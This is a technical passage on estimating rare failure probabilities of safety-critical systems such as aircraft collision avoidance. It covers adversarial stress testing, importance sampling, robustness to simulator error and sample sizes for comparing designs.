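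*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes the usual reward for an adversarial search. The adversary receives a fixed bonus for a failure. If the run ends without one, it receives a penalty equal to the closest distance to failure during the run. At all other steps, it receives the log-probability of its disturbance.

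The original version used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences and updates its estimate of each branch's value as results come in. The algorithm doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. If the tester can set the seed of the random number generator at each step, the search can choose seeds instead of disturbances.

A modified version of the small example shows how many simulator calls a graded signal can save. Suppose each run has 40 independent standard normal gusts, and the system fails if their sum divided by √40 exceeds 3.09. The failure probability is still 0.001. If the simulator returns this scaled sum as a score, the tester can make one call with every gust at zero and 40 more, raising a different gust each time. These calls show that all 40 gusts raise the score equally, and a few more calls that raise them all together by equal amounts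 reach the failure limit.

The search takes about 50 calls. If the simulator reports only pass or fail, the first 41 calls all pass and don't show which direction to search. In this example's most likely failure, every gust is only 0.49 standard deviations above average, so an engineer who tested one extreme gust at a time might never think of it.

Real scores are less convenient. A slightly stronger gust can make a collision-avoidance system switch from climbing to descending, so the miss distance can jump. The choice of score can also hide useful information. Corso and colleagues discuss a general score called *robustness*, which measures how far a run is from breaking a formal rule. For their aircraft separation rule of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the calculation has two steps:

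1. At each moment, subtract 500 from the horizontal separation and 100 from the vertical separation, and take the larger result.
2. Take the smallest of these values over the whole run. A negative value means that the aircraft broke the rule.

If two aircraft are never closer than 5,000 feet horizontally, this score is at least 4,500 whether they are level or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The larger horizontal distances dominate the score, so it gives the search no information about altitude. Corso and colleagues mention two remedies. The tester can put the quantities on a common scale, which requires knowing their ranges, or let an algorithm choose which quantity to work on at each stage.

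An adversary with too much freedom can cause failures that no policy could prevent. In a driving test, it can make another car swerve into the system's path from a metre away. The log-probability term discourages such behaviour only if the nominal distribution gives it a low probability. Corso and colleagues cite a method that adds penalties when other road users break traffic laws.

### The waiting time to beat

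At p = 0.001, random testing has a 26% chance of finding a failure within 300 calls, 63% within 1,000 and 95% within 3,000. The median wait is 693 calls. With a budget of 10,000 calls, random testing almost always finds a failure, so an adversarial search is useful there mainly for finding failures sooner, or for finding ones that are particularly likely or different from those already known.

A fair comparison with random testing counts every call the search uses, including those for tuning and those in attempts that find nothing. Suppose the tester uses 500 calls to tune a search, which then finds a failure after 50 more. Random testing would find at least one failure in 550 calls 42% of the time. If instead each attempt takes 200 calls and sometimes gets stuck, it must find a failure more than 18% of the time to beat 200 random runs. The random runs also help estimate p, which the search's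 runs usually don't.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, study a similar trade-off in ordinary software. A random test takes one unit of time, and a systematic test, chosen by analyzing the program, takes c units. They show that once c exceeds a certain limit, random testing is better on average, both for reaching a given confidence in the program and for finding as many errors as possible in a fixed time. Their earlier paper, *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, puts the limit at about four for 90% confidence, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, random testing does better when a systematic test takes more than 41 milliseconds.

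For a slow simulator, computing time outside the simulator matters little. If each run takes ten minutes, spending an extra minute choosing the disturbances raises c only to 1.1. But a method that makes four exploratory calls for every test it selects has a c of 5, which is over the limit of four. I wouldn't apply that limit directly to adaptive stress testing, since a search that learns from near misses can improve as it runs.

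The yearly ARCH competition compares falsification tools on shared benchmark models; the most recent results are in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026). But falsification ignores the nominal distribution, so doing well in the competition doesn't show that a tool will find likely failures.

### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) tested a search at almost exactly the failure rate considered here. They studied two simulated *agents*, programs that learn by trial and error. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The search could choose the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the initial pose) but not the randomness during the run.

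The outcome was only pass or fail, so there were no near misses to learn from. But agents fail more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the stored training runs to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. The search then drew 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and ran the final agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. If the agent passed, the search drew a new set.

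| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, nominal simulation | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate p within a factor of three, nominal simulation | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate p within a factor of three, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |
| Earlier training runs used to fit the predictor | 150,000 | 200,000 |

The first two rows give the median over five agents of the expected number of runs, and the next two use a 95% confidence requirement. Finding a failure took about 200 times fewer runs for the car and over 3,000 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating p with the same predictor took only 14 times fewer for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid, because an estimate has to account for every dangerous starting condition, while a search needs to find just one.

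These savings don't count the agent's training runs. That is reasonable for the developer, who had to train the agent anyway, but an outside tester without the records of those runs would have to generate them. With training runs counted, the search would need fewer runs than random testing only after finding about 150 of the car's failures. For the humanoid, which fails much more rarely, it would need fewer by the second failure. Either set of training runs would exceed a budget of 10,000 calls.

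The method also works only if the final agent's failures resemble those of its predecessors, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Their estimates of p are some evidence that the failures were similar in their tests, because a predictor that missed a large share of the final agent's failures would have made most estimates too low.

A simpler search replayed the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For most of the humanoid agents, this needed fewer runs than random testing, with a median of about 10,000. It found no failures in the driving agents, even though the median driving agent still failed about once in 1,000 runs. These agents had trained on a harder set of tracks, and fewer than 20 of the tracks they had failed on could occur in the test. They now passed all of those.

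### Why one failure gives no probability

Engineers can play back a failing run and decide what to change. *Policy Validation* lists five possible responses, which for the aircraft are to allow stronger manoeuvres, reduce the penalty for changing advisories, let the aircraft accelerate faster, solve for the policy on a finer grid, or not deploy the system. It also says that engineers can feel more confident that the policy is safe if the most likely failure seems extremely implausible. That advice needs care, because the probability of a single run is a poor guide to how often the system fails.

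Every complete run in the aircraft problem is improbable because there are so many possible runs. A collision that needs ten nonzero accelerations has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ from its starting state, or about one in a million billion. A typical run has about 20 nonzero accelerations and a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, about a thousand times lower. Lipkis and Agogino warn that people can easily misread such values as a sign of exceptionally low risk.

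Structural engineers have a way to turn the most likely failure into an estimate of p. They express the disturbances as independent standard normal variables and measure the distance β from the average to the nearest failing point. That point is the most likely failure. The approximation is then

p ≈ Pr(Z > β)

where Z is standard normal. It is exact when the boundary between passing and failing is flat. In the small example β is 3.09, so the approximation gives 0.001, the true value. It is also exact for the 40 gusts whose sum determines failure.

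With a curved boundary, the same formula can give a probability that is far too low. Suppose there are 100 standard normal inputs and the system fails whenever their distance from the average exceeds 12.2. The true failure probability is about 0.001, but the approximation gives about 10⁻³⁴. With so many inputs, a typical run is about 10 from the average, and 12.2 is only about three standard deviations above that typical distance. Each point on the boundary is very unlikely, but the boundary surrounds the average in every direction, and the formula counts only one.

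The approximation can also be too high. If the system fails only when X is between 3.09 and 3.10, the most likely failure is the same as in the small example, but p is about 0.00003, a thirtieth of the estimate. A single failing run at X = 3.095 could come from either system.

When disturbances vary continuously, which failure is most likely depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a disturbance X has a standard normal distribution and the system fails when X is above 3.2 or below −3.29. Measured by X, the most likely failure is just above 3.2. If the engineers record the disturbance as Y = e^X instead, the probability of every event stays the same, but the density of Y is about 500 times higher at the lower limit than at the upper one, so the most likely failure is now just below X = −3.29. Problems with discrete disturbances, such as the aircraft's three accelerations, don't have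 this ambiguity.

Running the search for longer doesn't necessarily reveal new failure modes. Lipkis and Agogino note that the best results of adaptive stress testing tend to be minor variations on one failure. Ten failing runs from the same search may therefore all belong to one failure mode, and their number can't be used to estimate p. Starting the search from many different states can uncover other modes, but each search starts over without using the results of earlier ones.

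### When the search finds nothing

By the rule of three, a thousand random runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.003 on the failure probability. A thousand calls in an unsuccessful adversarial search give no such bound, because the search doesn't sample from the nominal distribution. In Uesato and colleagues' driving test, for example, a search that replayed tracks found no failures in agents that random testing could make fail.

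A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only if the tester knows the search's *power*, which is how often it finds failures that exist. Suppose the tester initially puts the chance of a serious fault at 50%, and the search finds nothing. That chance falls to 17% if the search detects 80% of such faults, but only to 44% if it detects 20%.

The tester can estimate the power by running the search on systems known to be faulty, such as earlier versions of the same software. If the search finds a failure in each of 20 faulty versions, its power is above 86% with 95% confidence, provided the versions are representative. At 200 calls per search, this check takes 4,000 calls, which is 40% of a budget of 10,000 and more than a budget of 1,000 allows. The result also applies only to faults like those in the 20 versions, because a search that reliably finds one kind of failure may miss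 a new kind.

### Using a found failure to estimate p

A found failure can still help with estimation, because it shows where to centre a proposal distribution for importance sampling. Lipkis and Agogino at NASA build one from the output of adaptive stress testing. At each step, they shift a nominal disturbance so that its mean matches the disturbance in the found failure, except that with a small probability ε they leave it nominal. The usual importance weights then correct the estimate.

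A proposal centred on one failing run works only for that run's starting state. Lipkis and Agogino therefore also train a neural network, a *failure policy*, that takes any state and returns the most likely disturbance that leads to failure from there. One network can represent several failure modes. They tested it on a simple aircraft that drifts in gusty wind and fails if it lands too far to the left or right of a runway's centre line. The network learned to push the aircraft towards whichever side was nearer.

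After 25,000 training runs and 10 million sampling runs, Lipkis and Agogino estimated a failure probability of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. The true value was 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Nominal simulation would have needed about 2.5 trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure. But the method's relative variance per call was still over a million, compared with 999 for nominal simulation at p = 0.001, so the result doesn't show that the method would help at the failure rate considered here.

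Part of that variance probably comes from how the method mixes in nominal disturbances. A defensive mixture with 5% of whole runs nominal would cap the weights at 20, but Lipkis and Agogino apply the 5% to each of the ten steps separately, so almost no run is nominal from start to finish. Each step's ratio is still at most 20, but a run's weight is the product of all ten ratios and can in principle reach 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. Lipkis and Agogino also report that searches that haven't finished learning consistently give estimates that are too low.

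In slides on the same work, Lipkis and Agogino describe a test of ACAS sXu, a collision-avoidance system for small unmanned aircraft. The adversary controlled how the aircraft turned, climbed and accelerated, and a failure meant coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The trained failure policy caused failures in 97% of runs. This shows that the search was effective, but not that the system was unsafe, because the figure doesn't correct for how rarely pilots would fly the way the adversary did.

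Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, combine search and estimation from the beginning. Their adversary makes dangerous moves more common as it learns where they lead, and the method weights each step to correct for this. The method also updates its estimate of the failure probability after every step, so a new estimate for a dangerous position soon changes the estimates for the positions that lead to it.

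In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while the adversary controlled a patch of lava. The adversarial method's estimates of the failure probability, which was about 0.004, settled after an average of 552 runs and varied by about 5% between repetitions. Nominal simulation took 19,306 runs and still varied by about 11%. This is encouraging for a budget of 1,000 calls, although a grid with few positions is much easier to learn than a detailed simulation. The method also requires a simulator that lets the tester see the state and set the environment's moves at every step.

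Finding a failure quickly and estimating p require different sampling distributions, as Uesato and colleagues prove for a search that chooses starting conditions. A tester finds a failure in the fewest runs by repeating the start with the highest chance of failure, but learns nothing about the other starts. Estimating p with the least variance requires spreading the runs over all starts that can fail, following the square-root rule already given for the aircraft problem.

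Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, shows that the two aims can also lead to different kinds of failure. His example is a sequence of random digits, each 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A sequence counts as a failure if at most 60% of its digits are ones, or if between 97% and 99% are. A proposal that makes each digit a 1 with probability 0.6 produces the first kind, and one that uses 0.99 produces the second. Both find a failure in about two draws.

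Cohen prefers 0.99 for finding failures because each sequence found that way is far more probable under the nominal distribution. With 100 digits, a particular sequence with 99 ones is about 3 × 10²³ times as probable as a particular sequence with 60. But there are only 100 sequences with 99 ones and more than 10²⁸ with 60, so the second kind of failure accounts for about 86% of the failure probability. A tester who finds the most likely failure and builds a proposal around it alone would usually report about a seventh of the true failure probability.

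## How much does the failure probability depend on the simulator's assumptions?

Every estimate so far assumes that disturbances follow the nominal distribution and that the system responds as modelled. If either assumption is wrong, more runs make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real failure probability. Robustness analysis measures how much p changes when those assumptions change.

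### Sampling error and model error

Suppose real gusts in the small example have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. The failure limit of 3.09 is only 2.81 standard deviations above the average, and the failure probability is about 0.0025 instead of 0.001. This *model error* of 0.0015 is nearly five times the standard error of 10,000 nominal runs, which is 0.0003. With 100,000 runs, the standard error would fall to 0.0001, but the model error would not change.

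Rare failures are sensitive to such errors because their probability depends on the tail of the distribution. A 1% increase in the spread of the gusts raises p by about 11%. If the system failed whenever X exceeded 1, which happens in 16% of runs, the same increase would raise the failure probability by only 1.5%.

Engineers usually estimate the spread from recorded data. With n recorded gusts, the estimated standard deviation has a relative standard error of about 1/√(2n), which is 10% for 50 recordings. Reducing the resulting uncertainty in p to the sampling error of 10,000 runs takes about 540 recordings. A tester with 50 recordings and 10,000 runs would therefore gain more from 500 extra recordings than from any number of extra runs.

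*A Case Study on Quantifying Reliability under Extreme Risk Constraints* (2024), a paper on space missions, argues that when input data are sparse, the analysis must include the uncertainty in the input distributions themselves. A Bayesian tester does this by averaging p over the plausible values of the spread. If 50 gusts have a measured spread of exactly 1, a standard noninformative prior gives an average p of about 0.0016. This is higher than 0.001 because increasing the spread by 10% raises p by 0.0015, while decreasing it by 10% lowers p by only 0.0007.

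### A wrong acceleration limit

Errors in the simulated physics can matter even more. The textbook's collision-avoidance policy assumes that advisories can accelerate the aircraft vertically at no more than 1 m/s². *Policy Validation* tests the same policy with limits from 0 to 2 m/s² and plots the collision probability on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 0.1.

With an acceleration limit of zero, the advisories have no effect, and the starting ranges and random accelerations alone give a collision probability of about 0.11. At the intended limit of 1 m/s², the textbook's 10,000 runs gave an estimate of 0.0003. The policy and the random accelerations are the same in both cases, but the collision probability differs by a factor of several hundred.

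Lowering the acceleration limit has a larger effect than raising it. Without random accelerations, a level aircraft needs 12.5 seconds to climb or descend 50 m at the intended limit, 20 seconds at 0.25 m/s², and 12 seconds at 1.25 m/s². The higher limit saves only half a second because the advised vertical speed never exceeds 5 m/s. This fits the chapter's results, in which the policy performs poorly from some starting states at 0.25 m/s² and is only slightly safer at 1.25 m/s².

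The chapter recommends designing the policy with a simple model, which is less likely to include mistaken details, and testing it with the most complex model that engineers can justify. If the policy is too sensitive, engineers can use *robust dynamic programming* to find a replacement that chooses each action based on its value under the least favourable of several models.

### Reweighting old runs

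If only the distribution of the disturbances changes, the tester may not need new runs. Let P₀ be the old nominal distribution and P₁ the new one. Importance sampling with P₀ as the proposal then estimates the new failure probability from N stored runs as

p̂₁ = (1/N) Σ F(τᵢ) w(τᵢ), where w(τ) = P₁(τ)/P₀(τ)

As with any proposal, the tester must know the ratio of the densities, and P₀ must cover every failure that is possible under P₁.

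When the spread rises from 1 to 1.1, a failure at 3.09 has a weight of 2.1 and a failure at 4 has a weight of 3.6. Ten failures in 10,000 runs have a total weight of about 25, which gives a new failure probability of 0.0025. The relative standard error of this estimate is 32%, compared with 20% for 10,000 new runs at a spread of 1.1. Reusing the old runs is therefore as precise as making about 3,900 new ones, and it requires no more simulator calls.

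The ratio of the two probabilities can be estimated much more precisely than either probability. It equals the average weight of the failures, and these weights vary so little that ten failures are enough to estimate it to within about 6%. A tester can learn that the wider spread multiplies p by about 2.5 without knowing whether p is 0.0007 or 0.0013. For a robustness analysis, the ratio is often more useful than p.

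Larger changes need failures that the old runs rarely include, as the relative standard errors below show.

| Spread of the gusts | True p | Reweighting 10,000 old runs | 10,000 new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0010 | 32% | 32% |
| 1.1 | 0.0025 | 32% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 0.0050 | 35% | 14% |
| 1.3 | 0.0087 | 41% | 11% |
| 1.4 | 0.0137 | 79% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 0.0197 | infinite | 7% |

The reweighted estimate has infinite variance for any spread of √2 or more. At a spread of 1.5, a third of failures lie above 3.72, which only about one in 10,000 old runs reaches, so most reweighted estimates are too low.

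Reweighting also can't help if the old runs contain almost no failures. A batch of 1,000 nominal runs often contains none, and reweighting it then gives an estimate of zero under every alternative distribution. With the textbook's three collisions, every alternative estimate would depend on the same three runs.

Changing many inputs at once makes the weights more uneven. If failure depends on the sum of 40 gusts and each gust's spread rises by 10%, reweighting 10,000 old runs gives a relative error of 50% instead of 32%. If the spread rises by 20%, the error is about 280%.

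Runs from a good importance-sampling proposal are better for this purpose because they contain more failures. In the one-gust example, suppose we draw 1,000 calls from the curve centred on 3.09 and reweight them for the 10% wider spread. This estimates the new p with a relative error of about 5%.

### When the dynamics change

In the aircraft problem, stored runs can be reweighted if the probabilities of the random accelerations change, but a change to the acceleration limit requires new runs. For example, changing the probabilities of the three random accelerations from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 raises their standard deviation by about 10%. A stored run with k nonzero accelerations out of 40 then has the weight 1.2^k × 0.8^(40−k), which is 0.44 if k is 20 and 3.4 if k is 25. If the acceleration limit changes, an aircraft that follows an advisory moves differently from the first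 second, so the stored path is wrong and reweighting can't correct it.

Each alternative then needs its own runs, so dividing N calls equally among K alternatives leaves N/K for each. With ten alternatives and 10,000 calls, each estimate uses 1,000 runs and has a relative standard error of 100% if p is 0.001. With only 1,000 calls in total, about nine of the ten alternatives would show no failures.

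Such small batches can show differences that don't exist. If all ten alternatives have a p of 0.001, there is a 57% chance that at least one fails three or more times in its 1,000 runs and so appears at least three times as dangerous as it is. Small batches can also hide real differences. An alternative with a p of 0.0025 fails more often than one with a p of 0.001 in only about 70% of such comparisons. Ten batches of 1,000 runs can reliably detect a tenfold change in p, but not a doubling.

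Varying several assumptions at once makes better use of the runs than varying one at a time. Suppose the tester has 10,000 runs and ten assumptions, each with an ordinary and an unfavourable value. Varying one at a time gives 1,000 runs with each assumption's unfavourable value. If the tester instead picks one of the two values at random for every assumption in every run, each assumption has about 5,000 runs with each value. Comparing the failure rates in these two groups gives the assumption's average effect over all settings of the others.

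Varying several assumptions at once can also reveal combinations that lead to failure. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of a Californian water agency's long-range plan. The study ran a computer model with 200 sets of assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The plan missed its cost goal in 120 of them. Three of the six uncertain quantities explained the high costs, but only when less rain, less water reaching the aquifers and a larger effect of climate on imported water occurred together, so changing one assumption at a time would have missed this.

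One model run for each set of assumptions was enough to show whether their plan met its goal. This approach is much harder when failures are random, because estimating the failure probability p for 200 sets of assumptions with 10,000 runs each would take two million simulator calls.

### Worst-case bounds

Instead of testing chosen alternatives, a tester can ask for the highest p under any distribution sufficiently close to the nominal one. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier:

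D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(τ) ln[P₁(τ)/P₀(τ)]

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Swapping P₁ and P₀ changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense.

For a single event, the worst case has a simple form. To raise the failure probability from p to q with the smallest divergence, the altered distribution multiplies the probability of every failing run by q/p and that of every passing run by (1 − q)/(1 − p). If the divergence may be at most η, the worst-case probability is the largest q for which

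q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ η

If the failure probability p under the simulator's assumptions is 0.001, a divergence of 0.001 from those assumptions allows the failure probability q under other assumptions to be as high as about 0.0027. A divergence of 0.01 allows q to reach about 0.008. The calculation needs no new simulator calls, but it treats p as known. If p was estimated from ten failures, the tester should use an upper confidence limit for p instead of the estimate.

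Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, shows that the worst-case increase is proportional to √η when the divergence η is small. For a failure probability p, the increase is about √(2pη). Relative to p, this is √(2η/p), which grows as failures become rarer. Lam's main example is the chance that the hundredth customer in a queue waits longer than a set time, which is 0.52 with one server and 0.084 with five. A divergence of 0.005, roughly equivalent to a 10% error in the service rate, raises the chance by up to about 23% with one server and 81% with five.

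#### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

The main objection is that the worst case may be physically implausible. Widening the spread of the gusts by 10% gives a divergence of 0.0097 and a p of 0.0025, less than a third of the worst case of 0.008. To reach 0.008, gusts just above 3.09 must become eight times as common while those just below become slightly rarer. Nothing in the atmosphere would cause such a jump exactly at this system's failure threshold.

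*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) extends the objection to a broad class of divergences. For these divergences, the set of distributions within any fixed radius of the nominal one includes some with heavier tails, which unavoidably inflate worst-case tail risks.

Other measures of closeness don't necessarily help. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, use the *Wasserstein distance*, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the small example, the smallest radius that includes the 10% wider spread is 0.1. At that radius, the worst-case p is 0.019, because the adversary can move all the gusts between about 2.07 and 3.09 up to the failure limit. If the system fails only above 6, the nominal p is one in a billion, but the worst-case p at the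 same radius is at least 0.00028. Ahn and colleagues prove that, in general, the worst-case probability falls far more slowly than the nominal one as failures become rarer. They also give an efficient way to sample the worst case, but it requires knowing the shape of the failure region, which someone testing a black box doesn't know.

The radius is also hard to justify, and small changes in it matter. Lam argues that it should represent the statistical uncertainty of the input model. In the small example, if the gusts are normal and only their spread is estimated from data, the average divergence between the fitted and true distributions is about 1/(2n) for n recordings, or 0.01 for 50 recordings and 0.001 for 500. The argument is weaker if the gusts may not be normal, because 50 recordings have only about a 5% chance of including a gust above 3.09 and therefore provide little information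 about the tail.

Experts can restrict the type of distribution allowed as well as the radius. If they accept that gusts are normally distributed but not the exact mean or spread, a divergence of 0.01 allows p to rise to only about 0.0028 instead of 0.008. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) offers a less drastic restriction. It uses a family of divergences in which Kullback–Leibler gives the heaviest worst-case tails, and a modeller can use expert opinion about the tail to choose one that gives lighter tails.

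For a system that acts over time, the tester must also decide whether the radius applies to one disturbance or to a whole run. The divergences of independent disturbances add up, so if each of 40 gusts has a 10% wider spread, the divergence for the run is 0.39. A bound with that radius for the whole run allows p to reach about 0.1, although the wider spread actually gives a p of only 0.0025. Lam avoids some of this overestimate by requiring every step to follow the same altered distribution.

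#### Bounds from partial information

Jin and Sun (2025), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains*, replace the nominal distribution and the radius with a list of what is known about each input, such as its range or its average within certain intervals. They then calculate the highest and lowest p that any distribution with those properties allows. The system is certifiably safe if the highest value is within the permitted limit and certifiably unsafe if the lowest value exceeds it. Otherwise, the available information is insufficient to certify the system as either.

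The small example shows that knowing about the tail of X limits p far more than knowing its mean and standard deviation. If the tester knows only that X has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, p could be as high as 0.095. If the tester also knows that X exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, p can be no higher than 0.00135.

The method assumes independent inputs. With four representative values for each of ten inputs, it evaluates about a million combinations for each candidate distribution. Jin and Sun use sampling to reduce this number by up to a factor of 100. This still leaves too many evaluations for a budget of 10,000, so a tester would need a fast surrogate of the simulator.

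### Which inputs matter most?

A tester who can't check every assumption needs to know which ones to check first. For the parameters of the nominal distribution, the stored failures already contain an answer. Differentiating p = Σ F(τ)P(τ) with respect to a parameter θ and dividing by p gives

d ln p/dθ = the average of d ln P(τ)/dθ over the failing runs

Increasing the spread of the gusts by a small fraction ε changes ln P by ε(x² − 1), so the sensitivity is the average of x² − 1 over the failures. Its true value is 10.4, so a 1% increase in the spread raises p by about 11%. An estimate from ten failures has a standard error of about 0.6. For an input that has no effect on failure, the true value is zero and the standard error is about 0.45, so ten failures are enough to tell the two inputs apart.

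Ten failures are not enough when the effect is spread over many inputs. If the sum of 40 gusts determines failure, the sensitivity to each gust's spread is only 0.26, and ten failures estimate it with a standard error of about 0.55. Reducing the standard error to half the sensitivity would take about 180 failures, or 180,000 nominal runs. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) instead derive bounds on such sensitivities that don't depend on a particular simulation method.

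*Global* measures rank inputs by how much of the variance in the pass/fail outcome they explain over their whole range. The *closed Sobol index* of a group of inputs is the share of that variance explained by knowing all their values. When failures are rare, single inputs can explain very little. In the 40-gust example, the indices of the individual gusts add up to just over 1%, because a single gust rarely determines whether the run fails.

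*Shapley effects*, a measure borrowed from game theory, divide the whole variance among the inputs. An input's Shapley effect is how much the index of a group of inputs rises when that input joins, averaged over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time. The effects add up to 100% even if the inputs are correlated, and each of the 40 gusts has an effect of 2.5%.

*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate these effects from a single sample of failures. The method compares the distribution of the inputs among failures with their overall distribution, which requires no simulator calls beyond those used to estimate p. In a test on a formula with 30 correlated inputs and a failure probability of about 0.001, estimates of the underlying Sobol indices became roughly stable with 5,000 to 6,000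 failures.

At that probability, nominal simulation would take about five million runs to produce 5,000 failures, so the method needs few simulator calls only if the failures already exist. A good importance-sampling proposal could produce thousands of failures from 10,000 calls, though they would have unequal weights.

Monteiro and colleagues' other main test used a ten-input forest fire model with a failure probability of about 0.0001 and 5,400 failures. Three ways of estimating the distribution of the failures gave similar Shapley effects, but all three missed the reference values, so their agreement did not show that they were accurate.

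### Correcting the simulator with real trials

All these analyses require someone to suspect which assumptions might be wrong. Real trials can reveal errors that nobody suspected. Recent work in robotics combines a few real trials with many simulated ones.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference*. The tester recreates each real trial in the simulator and records both results. The corrected estimate is

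average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

The correction removes the simulator's average bias if the real trials are a random sample of the situations of interest. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same correction to robot manipulation, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm that picks up objects, scoring its performance from 0 to 1. They used 60 objects in paired real and simulated trials, and up to 700 more in simulation only. Adding the simulations reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed to reach the same width. The paired trials took 300 real attempts and 6,000 simulator calls, because each object's score came from five real attempts and 100 simulated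 ones.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. In this test, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With another policy and a correlation of 0.59, the method saved over 20% of the real trials. When the correlation was about −0.05, adding simulations did not narrow the interval. Even with a good simulator, uncertainty in the correction limits how narrow the interval can get, and only more paired trials or a better simulator can lower that limit. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) criticizes bias-correction methods because a large supply of simulations doesn't bring a proportional gain in knowledge about real performance.

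When failures occur once in 1,000 runs, sixty real trials will usually contain no failure, and an interval 0.16 wide is 160 times as large as p. With pass/fail results, the correction reduces the variance only if the simulator and reality disagree less often than the system fails. By the rule of three, showing that they disagree in fewer than one trial in 1,000 takes about 3,000 paired trials with no disagreement. The same number of real trials with no failure would show that p is below 0.001 without a simulator.

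When failures are this rare, a few dozen real trials are more useful for checking the simulator's assumptions than for estimating the failure probability. Sixty flights are too few to measure a collision probability of 0.001, but they could show whether the aircraft takes five seconds or twenty to reach a vertical rate of 5 m/s.

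## Can designs be compared for safety against efficiency with so few failures?

A trade analysis compares versions of a design by measuring each on safety and efficiency and discarding those that another version dominates. With 10,000 nominal runs and failure probabilities near 0.001, it can distinguish designs whose safety differs about tenfold, but it can't reliably rank two that differ by a factor of two, because that takes about 47,000 runs of each.

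### The textbook's trade-off curves

*Policy Validation* plots the collision probability against the average number of advisory changes for three families of policies. The first varies the rule of thumb's altitude threshold (normally 50 m), and the second varies its time threshold (normally 30 seconds). The third comes from dynamic programming with a penalty of θ for a collision and 1 − θ for each advisory change. The textbook's original policy, in which the penalty for a collision is 100 times that for a change, corresponds to a θ of about 0.99.

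When θ is near 0, the dynamic-programming policy issues no advisories and collisions are common. As θ approaches 1, collisions become rare but the policy changes its advisories more often. At the same level of safety, dynamic programming makes fewer advisory changes than either version of the rule of thumb.

The textbook computed these curves exactly, without random runs, but with a black-box simulator every point on a curve needs its own batch of runs.

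Sampling could reproduce much of the plot with relatively few runs, because the collision probabilities on its vertical axis range from 0 to 0.15. Distinguishing 0.10 from 0.05 takes about 430 runs per policy. But the policies anyone would want to fly are at the bottom of the plot, where 0.001 and 0.0005 look the same and take many more runs to distinguish.

Varying a weight such as θ can also miss good designs. Suppose design A has no false alarms and a failure probability of 0.010, B has one false alarm per flight and a failure probability of 0.006, and C has two and 0.001. None dominates another. B beats A only if a false alarm counts for less than 0.004 of failure probability, and beats C only if it counts for more than 0.005, so no weight selects B. Lee, Chew and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Simulation Models*, prefer to find the whole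 frontier, because a design chosen by weights can become inferior when the decision maker's preferences change.

### How many runs a comparison takes

A comparison can go wrong by declaring a difference that doesn't exist or by missing one that does. The usual standard allows the first error 5% of the time and requires an 80% chance, or *power*, of detecting a real difference. For failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, the number of runs per design is then about

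n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Failure probabilities | Runs per design |
|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.0005 | 47,000 |
| 0.001 and 0.002 | 23,500 |
| 0.001 and 0.003 | 7,800 |
| 0.001 and 0.005 | 2,900 |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 1,050 |

The formula assumes normal distributions, which is a rough approximation when one design fails about once in its batch. For the last row, an exact test has a power of about 78%, so the approximation causes little error there.

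Comparing efficiency takes far fewer runs than comparing safety. If one design issues advisories in 30% of runs and another in 20%, about 290 runs of each are enough to detect the difference. A trade-off plot based on 300 runs per design therefore shows efficiency fairly well but gives almost no information about safety.

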